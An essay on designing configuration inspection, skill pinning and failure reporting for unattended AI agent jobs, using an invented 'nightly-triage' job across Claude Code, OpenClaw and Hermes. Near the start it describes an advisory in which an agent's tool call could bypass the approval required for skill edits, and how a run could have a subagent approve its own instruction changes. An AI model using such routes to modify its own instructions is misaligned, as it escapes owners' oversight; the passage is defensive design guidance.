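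*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes rules for such edits. A loaded skill can't change during a session. If the agent tries to modify it, a person must approve or reject the edit, and the system logs the decision with the hashes from before and after, even if the edit is rejected. An approved edit counts as a new skill, which somebody must verify before the next session.

OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature can require approval for skill changes. According to GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026), an advisory dated 2 July, an agent's tool call could bypass this requirement and apply a change in versions before 2026.5.6. The advisory covers only that feature and configuration, and rates the severity as medium (5.3).

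A run should not approve changes to its own instructions, and the harness can enforce this only if the approval comes from somewhere the agent can't write to. A value in the agent's own request does not count as approval, whatever it is called. The same restriction should cover the job definition, the lock file and any memory that later runs load. It should also cover subagents and chained jobs, because otherwise a run could have one of them approve its proposal.

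### Pinning and late security fixes

The main objection to pinning is that it delays repairs along with unwanted changes. *From Registry to Repository* looked at 1,295 skills that developers had copied from a registry and never updated. The originals of 40.2% of them had since changed, so those copies lacked the updates.

The study doesn't separate security fixes from other updates, so it can't show how much protection those developers lost. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits, and found that few security-motivated changes came with a drop in the risk that scanners reported. Either many of these changes achieved little, or the scanners missed the improvement. The second is plausible, given how often scanners disagree.

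For some fixes the cost of delay is much clearer. A team that pinned OpenClaw to a version before 2026.5.6 and forgot about it would still have the Skill Workshop fault. A pin therefore needs a review date and a quick route for urgent updates. The owner of nightly-triage could handle a new version of a skill in stages:

1. A program outside the run checks for new versions every day and sends the owner the differences. The job continues with the approved version.
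2. The owner tries the new version on saved issues, with a posting tool that only writes drafts, and compares the labels. In Hermes, the owner can create a second copy of the job with `--paused`, which keeps it from starting on its schedule. Starting the copy by hand can also resume its schedule, so the owner should check after each trial that it is still paused.
3. If several jobs share the skill, one low-risk job uses the new version for three nights before the others get it.
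4. If the update repairs a published security fault, a reviewer reads it the same day and skips the three-night trial. If the fault is serious and no repair exists, the owner pauses the affected jobs.

If the owner instead checked for updates every 30 days, a fix arriving at a random time would wait 15 days on average. With daily checks and a three-night trial, an ordinary fix takes less than a week if somebody reads the message promptly. A job that always uses the latest version gets both fixes and harmful updates at its next run.

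The waiting period protects a job only if someone is likely to find a problem in the meantime. A popular public skill has other users and scanners that may report a problem within days. Nobody outside the team will test "issue-triage", so delaying that skill without reviewing it achieves nothing.

Review dates can also differ between components. Huang and colleagues found that frequent changes were concentrated in a few complex skills closely tied to particular projects. "Issue-triage" depends on one repository's labels and policies, so it probably needs a review every month or two. "Team-digest" mostly describes how to write a short summary, so it can wait for the job's `review_by` date in March.

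## Designing configuration inspection

The owner of nightly-triage may have approved every skill in the lock file and still not know what tonight's run will get. A colleague may have moved a file since the approval, or the scheduler may add something that the job definition doesn't mention. An inspection command lets the owner find out in the afternoon, when there is still time to fix it. Its report should cover:

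- the resolved configuration, meaning the values that remain after the harness has combined every file, flag and default;
- the source of each value;
- what the harness will leave out, and why;
- what nobody can know until the run is under way.

### An inspection report for nightly-triage

Suppose the team moved the job to a hosted scheduler on Monday. Like Claude's cloud scheduled tasks, this scheduler adds every connector on the owner's account to a new task unless the owner removes it. On Tuesday, a colleague tidied the team's skills repository. That afternoon the owner runs an invented inspection command and gets this:

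```
nightly-triage: NOT READY    2 errors
next run 2026-12-09 02:00    compared with approval of 2026-12-01

SKILLS
  ok       issue-triage     job definition     unchanged
  MISSING  team-digest      job definition     present at last approval
           expected: team-digest/SKILL.md
           found:    team-digest.md

INSTRUCTION FILES
  ok       docs/triage-policy.md   job definition   unchanged

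CONNECTORS
  ok       issue_tracker    job definition     3 tools    credential set
  ok       team_chat        job definition     1 tool     credential set
  EXTRA    mailbox          owner's account    12 tools   credential set
           not in job definition; new since last approval

LEFT OUT
  CLAUDE.md        not in job definition
  calendar         owner removed it from this task

NOT KNOWN UNTIL THE RUN
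  text of new issues; whether each service responds at 02:00
```

The skill was missing because the colleague had replaced its folder, which held one file, with the file itself. Anthropic's undated guide *Debug your configuration* lists the same mistake for Claude Code, which finds a skill only if it has its own folder with a SKILL.md inside. The owner restores the folder and runs the inspection again. Without the "found" line, the owner might open the repository, see a file called `team-digest.md` and decide that the inspection was wrong.

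The mailbox connector came from the owner's account. The owner removed the calendar when creating the task but overlooked the mailbox. In this scheduler, the `tools` list in the job definition limits only the connectors the definition names, so the run would get all 12 mailbox tools. Rereading the job definition wouldn't reveal the problem because the definition is correct. The owner has to remove the mailbox from the task. In a program built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer kit based on Claude Code, the owner could instead turn on `strictMcpConfig`. According to the *Agent SDK reference* (for version 0.3.323), Claude Code then uses only the servers the program passes to it and ignores claude.ai connectors.

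For an unattended job, unapproved access should be an error, even though the job could do its work with the extra connector. Nobody reads warnings at 02:00, so if the inspection only issued a warning, the run would start with access that nobody approved.

### Resolving the configuration without running it

An inspector that reimplements the rules for merging settings files can report a configuration that no run will use. Version 0.14.0 of ClaudeWrapper, a third-party library for Claude Code, avoids this by returning the settings files unmerged. Its developers explain that the merging rules are complicated and not fully documented, so a copy might behave differently from Claude Code. Their caution seems justified, since even their list of settings files differs from the one Anthropic published in October 2026. Their list includes a private file in the user's home folder that Anthropic's leaves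 out, and it lacks managed settings.

The inspector should call the same code that the run uses, with the same inputs. In the OpenClaw skill-filter defect, the main session and the scheduled job called the same function, but only the main session passed the filter to it. To catch a defect like that, the inspection has to start where the scheduled job starts, with the same account, folder and flags.

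Anthropic's SDK has a function, `resolveSettings()`, that comes close to this. It merges the settings with the same code as Claude Code, without starting Claude Code, and returns the merged result, the source of each top-level setting and the raw contents of each file. Anthropic labels it an alpha feature and lists three ways in which its result can differ from a live session:

- It doesn't run `policyHelper`, a program that an administrator can configure to supply managed settings.
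- It doesn't fetch the settings that an organisation manages from Anthropic's server, although the caller can pass them in.
- It returns the default permission mode as written, even where a live session would ignore it. A project file that selects `bypassPermissions` would make the job look less restricted than it is.

The settings documentation of October 2026 adds a fourth. When Claude Code starts in a subfolder of a repository, it normally reads the private local settings file at the repository's root, but `resolveSettings()` always reads that file from the starting folder. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals in this file, so if the owner once approved `gh issue close` that way and nightly-triage starts in a subfolder, the inspection omits a permission that the run has. This error is worse than the one about `bypassPermissions`, which would only lead the owner to investigate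 a nonexistent problem. Starting the job at the root avoids the omission.

Reporting the exact settings supplied by a `policyHelper` program would require running it, but an inspection that executes programs could have side effects. The inspector should not run the helper, and should list the settings it supplies as unknown. Running a project's own hooks or scripts would be riskier still.

An owner may inspect a project to decide whether to trust it. Gemini CLI helps by scanning a folder before the user answers the trust question. According to Google's undated guide, the trust dialog lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills that the scan found.

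Connectors are harder to inspect safely, because the harness usually has to connect to a server to learn which tools it offers, and connecting to a local server means starting it. brewpirate, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, warns that `claude mcp list` starts local servers to check their health and advises using the command only in trusted folders. In documentation that covers version 2.1.296, Anthropic explains that a server from the project's own file stays "pending" until somebody approves it, and that the command doesn't connect to pending servers. But an approved server does start, and its code may have changed since the approval.

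An inspector could show the tool list saved at the last approval, along with its date, without starting any servers. A separate option could connect to the servers and fetch the current list. Claude Code has a similar optional cache, which lets it show the saved list's age and number of tools for a remote server it has used before.

Inspection should also leave the configuration unchanged. Claude Code's `/doctor` command used to print a read-only report. Since version 2.1.205, it also proposes repairs, such as trimming CLAUDE.md, and asks for confirmation before making them, according to Anthropic's *Week 28 · July 6–10, 2026* (2026). This is convenient for routine cleanup, but an owner investigating a failed overnight run could change the file that caused the failure. For that purpose, running `claude doctor` from an ordinary terminal is better because it prints its findings without starting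 a session or changing anything.

### Sources, states and secrets

To fix a wrong value, the owner has to know which file to edit. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule with the settings file it comes from, so an owner who finds an unexpected permission to close issues knows where to remove it. The `/status` command only lists the files that Claude Code loaded. `resolveSettings()` gives one source for each top-level setting, but all the permission rules are under a single setting, `permissions`, and may come from several files. To find the source of one rule, a caller has to search the raw contents of each file.

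The third-party inspector *midden 0.4.0* returns the effective value of a setting and what each file contributed, and marks a single value as "shadowed" if a higher level overrides it. This shows an owner why an edit to a file had no effect. The inspector never marks lists as shadowed, because Claude Code merges them.

The report also has to distinguish between absent, empty and invalid lists. In OpenClaw, an absent `skills` line can mean every skill, while an empty list means none. If an inspector prints a blank for both, the owner can't tell the widest setting from the narrowest. An invalid value needs its own label because the harness may have skipped it and used something else.

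For MCP servers, Claude Code separates more states than these, as Anthropic documents.

| Status | Meaning | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending approval | The project's file defines the server, and nobody has approved it | The owner |
| Rejected | A settings entry refuses the server | Whoever maintains that settings file |
| Disabled | The project's list of disabled servers includes it | The owner |
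| Blocked by policy | The organisation refuses the server | An administrator |
| Not configured | The entry has an empty address | Whoever set up the entry |
| Failed to connect | Claude Code tried to connect and couldn't | Depends on the error |

These labels save time because each suggests a different next step. But `claude mcp list` doesn't show rejected servers, so the owner has to look one up by name with `claude mcp get`. Neither command shows a server blocked by an allowlist or denylist in the managed MCP configuration. If the chat server is missing from the list, its owner may spend an hour checking the spelling of an entry that only an administrator can unblock. An organisation may have reasons to keep its policy private, but a "blocked by policy" label would reveal little and would send the owner to the right person.

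An inspector can also report that a project has no configuration when it was given the wrong path. *midden 0.4.0* stops with an error if someone mistypes the project's path. According to a comment in its code, it would otherwise resolve an empty report "as if it were real state".

A report that people paste into chat messages and support tickets must not contain credentials. It can still show that a credential exists, which variable holds it and whose account it belongs to. When a token in an MCP configuration has a stray space at the end, Claude Code names the affected field, such as `headers.Authorization`, without printing the token. When it prints server addresses, it shows variable names instead of the variables' values. It omits the text of some connection errors because that text could include an address that contains a secret. This leaves the owner with less information about the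 error, but leaking a token would be worse.

An inspector should also check that a credential variable exists and isn't empty before it prints "credential set". If an MCP entry refers to a variable that doesn't exist, Claude Code normally warns the user and loads the server with the variable's name in place of its value. Anthropic notes that in a remote server's address and headers, Claude Code treats some credential variables as empty instead, with no warning.

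### Why two views can disagree

In Claude Code, `/skills` lists skills from the project, the user and plugins. The skills section of `/context` also includes the skills bundled with Claude Code. Both views are correct, but `/skills` helps people manage the skills they have installed, while `/context` shows what fills the model's context. If the owner of nightly-triage sees two entries in `/skills`, they may be wrong to conclude that the model can choose between only two skills.

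Timing causes other disagreements. A skill's header can register a hook, but `/hooks` doesn't list that hook until a user or Claude invokes the skill. The `/context` breakdown omits a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder because Claude Code loads that file only when needed. The 02:00 run may include both the hook and the file.

The most serious difference is between the session the owner inspects and the scheduled run. The slash commands describe an interactive session, but the scheduled job uses `-p`, which connects the project's servers without approval unless bare mode is on. The owner could therefore see a database server marked "pending approval" in the afternoon and reasonably assume that nightly-triage can't use it, but the job could still connect to it that night.

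The table compares the main commands with what the owner of an unattended job needs, according to Anthropic's guides.

| Command | What it shows | What the owner still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `/context` | System prompt, tools, memory files, skills and messages in the current session, by category | Files that load later; enforced limits |
| `/permissions` | Each rule and its source file | Limits set by credentials and outside services |
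| `/status` | The settings files in use | Which file set each value |
| `/doctor` | Installation faults, invalid settings, unused extensions, proposed repairs | A view that can't lead to changes |
| `claude doctor` | Installation and settings faults, read-only | The resolved configuration |

The commands in the table suit a person who wants to know why Claude just ignored an instruction. None of them starts from a job or compares the configuration with an approved version. The owner of nightly-triage has to combine their output and adjust it for the differences between an interactive session and a `-p` run.

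An owner can narrow the gap by inspecting through `-p` itself. Since version 2.1.205, a `-p` run with `/mcp` in the prompt prints a text summary of the servers' status. If the run uses the job's own flags and folder, the summary should be closer to what the job will get. But a `-p` session also runs the project's hooks, so this check is appropriate only for a repository the owner already trusts.

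Owners can also misread a clean test. Anthropic suggests that they start Claude Code with an empty configuration folder to find out whether their own settings cause a problem. Managed settings still apply in that session. Connectors also load if the user signs in with a claude.ai account, so an owner who sees the mailbox there might wrongly conclude that it is built in.

### Visible and quiet failures

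A visible failure stops the run, changes the exit code or triggers a message to someone, but a quiet failure leaves a run that looks normal. For example, after Claude Code skips an invalid entry for the chat server, a scheduler that checks only the exit code will record the run as successful.

The evidence is in the structured output. The `system/init` event, which Claude Code emits near the start of a run, lists skipped entries in its `mcp_server_errors` field. A similar field, `plugin_errors`, covers plugins that Claude Code has disabled because something they depend on is missing, as Anthropic's changelog records. A small program that starts nightly-triage could use the event like this:

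1. Start the run with streaming structured output and wait for `system/init`.
2. Stop the run if either error field contains an entry.
3. Compare the servers and tools with the job definition, and stop the run if any are missing or extra.
4. Otherwise, let the run continue and save the event in the run record.

The third step is necessary because the error fields list only errors, and the mailbox connector is valid, so it causes none. The program also has to interpret the status "pending" with care. According to Anthropic, a remote server with a saved tool list can have that status at the start and connect when Claude first calls one of its tools. The run doesn't wait for the program to finish its checks, so a stop may come after the first tool call. Once Claude Code receives the stop signal, it starts no new calls.

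Hooks can fail just as quietly. Suppose the owner writes a hook to check the channel before each post but misspells the tool's name in the matcher, the field that selects which calls trigger the hook. The hook appears in `/hooks` but never runs, so every post goes out unchecked. If the owner writes the matcher as a list, Claude Code can reject it and load none of that file's other hooks either. `claude doctor` reports the invalid list. To catch the misspelled name, the owner needs a test that attempts a post to the wrong channel and confirms that the hook blocks it.

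Hermes makes a bad configuration visible by sending one alert and blocking the job before it calls the model. It also records delivery failures separately from failures in the agent's work. As of 24 November 2026, a run that finishes but whose output never reaches the channel gets the status `delivery_failed`.

Hermes has a command for checks between runs, `hermes cron doctor`, which changes nothing and exits with code 1 while any finding remains. Nous Research lists what it examines in each active job, including a failed last run, a failed delivery, a late start, a missing script and a working folder that no longer exists. The list doesn't include the state of skills or connectors, which the preflight check covers at run time. If somebody deletes a credential file at noon that "team-digest" needs, the doctor would probably still exit with code 0 that afternoon. The preflight check would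 block the job at 02:00, and only then would the doctor report the problem, as a failed last run. A harness should let the owner run the preflight check by hand, so that they can find the missing file before the job is due.

The doctor can also report too much. If the owner's computer was asleep at 02:00 and Hermes ran the job late, the doctor keeps exiting with 1 until the next run starts on time, even if the late run succeeded. For a nightly job, this can cause a full day of alerts about a digest the team has already read. It would be better to give findings about past runs a different exit code from findings that threaten the next run.

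Exit codes need precise definitions because scripts act on them. OpenClaw's *Lint and post-upgrade modes*, an undated guide, defines three for `openclaw doctor --lint`: 0 for no findings at the chosen severity, 1 for at least one, and 2 if the check itself failed. Scripts can therefore distinguish a bad configuration from an unchecked one. Each finding in the JSON output has an identifier, a severity, a message and often the setting's path and a suggested fix, so another program can record it or compare it with earlier findings.

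Some combinations of options can still hide a problem. If a script uses `--json` without `--lint`, the command exits with 0 even when the JSON contains `"ok": false`. Somebody who replaces `--lint` with `--json` to make the output easier to parse will therefore get a success code whatever the command finds. Filtering by severity can also hide problems. OpenClaw's own example treats an unset value as a warning, even though it will stop the gateway (the background service) from starting. With `--severity-min error`, the command could print nothing and exit with 0 although the service can't start. A script for an unattended job should use `--lint --json` and include warnings.

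### What a good inspection can miss

Inspection can list the on-demand files a run might load, but it can't predict which ones will load. For a version of nightly-triage with access to the code, the report could list `payments/CLAUDE.md` as a file that will load if the model opens a file in that folder. The run record will show whether `payments/CLAUDE.md` loaded.

The configuration can also change between an inspection at 16:40 and the run at 02:00, so the harness should repeat the checks at the start of the run and compare the configuration's hash with that of the version the owner inspected. The afternoon inspection is still useful because it gives the owner time to fix problems.

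A configuration can pass every check and still allow too much. If the owner had added the mailbox to the job definition by mistake, the report would show it as "ok", with its source and a valid credential, because inspection compares the run with the definition, not with the task. A reviewer could spot the mistake more easily if the report listed the tools that can write or send first, since nightly-triage needs only three such tools and a fourth would stand out.

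An accurate report is useless if nobody reads it. The last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, is that a protection mechanism should be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely. They argued that users make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches how they picture what they want to protect. This favours organising the inspection report under headings such as "skills" and "connectors" rather than listing settings files, because the owner thinks about what the job can do, not where the harness stores each value. The principle is based on design experience, not an experiment with configuration reports.

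The vendor's 93% approval figure for permission prompts was measured, but it applies only partly to inspection reports. A prompt covers a single action and interrupts someone who wants to get on with a task. Nobody is waiting while the owner reads an inspection report, which might improve attention, but the report covers dozens of items, which might reduce it. Prompts and reports are both repetitive. Most contain nothing that needs action, and a reader can easily get used to that.

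The harness can reduce the repetition by reporting only what has changed since the last approved version. If the configuration of nightly-triage changes on 12 nights a year, the owner gets 12 short messages instead of 365 full reports, 353 of which contain nothing new. Hermes limits its failure alerts in a similar way. It sends an alert when a job first fails with a particular error, a reminder if the fault persists for six hours, and a new alert at once if a different error occurs. For inspection, silence could also mean that the check has stopped working, so the harness should send a brief confirmation every week or so.

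The full report should remain available, because a list of differences doesn't show mistakes already in the approved version. If the owner approved the mailbox by mistake in December, the mailbox will never appear as a difference. The `review_by` date is a good occasion to read the full report.

A team can test whether its report works by planting a fault. The owner adds an unneeded connector to a copy of the job, gives the resulting report to five colleagues who haven't seen it, and asks each whether the job is ready to run. If each reader had only a 50% chance of noticing the connector, all five would notice it about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$), so five out of five would be fairly good evidence that most readers find it. If two or three miss it, the owner can move connectors higher in the report and try again with other people. The test will probably overstate how well the report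 works, since colleagues who have been asked a question read more carefully than an owner doing a routine check.
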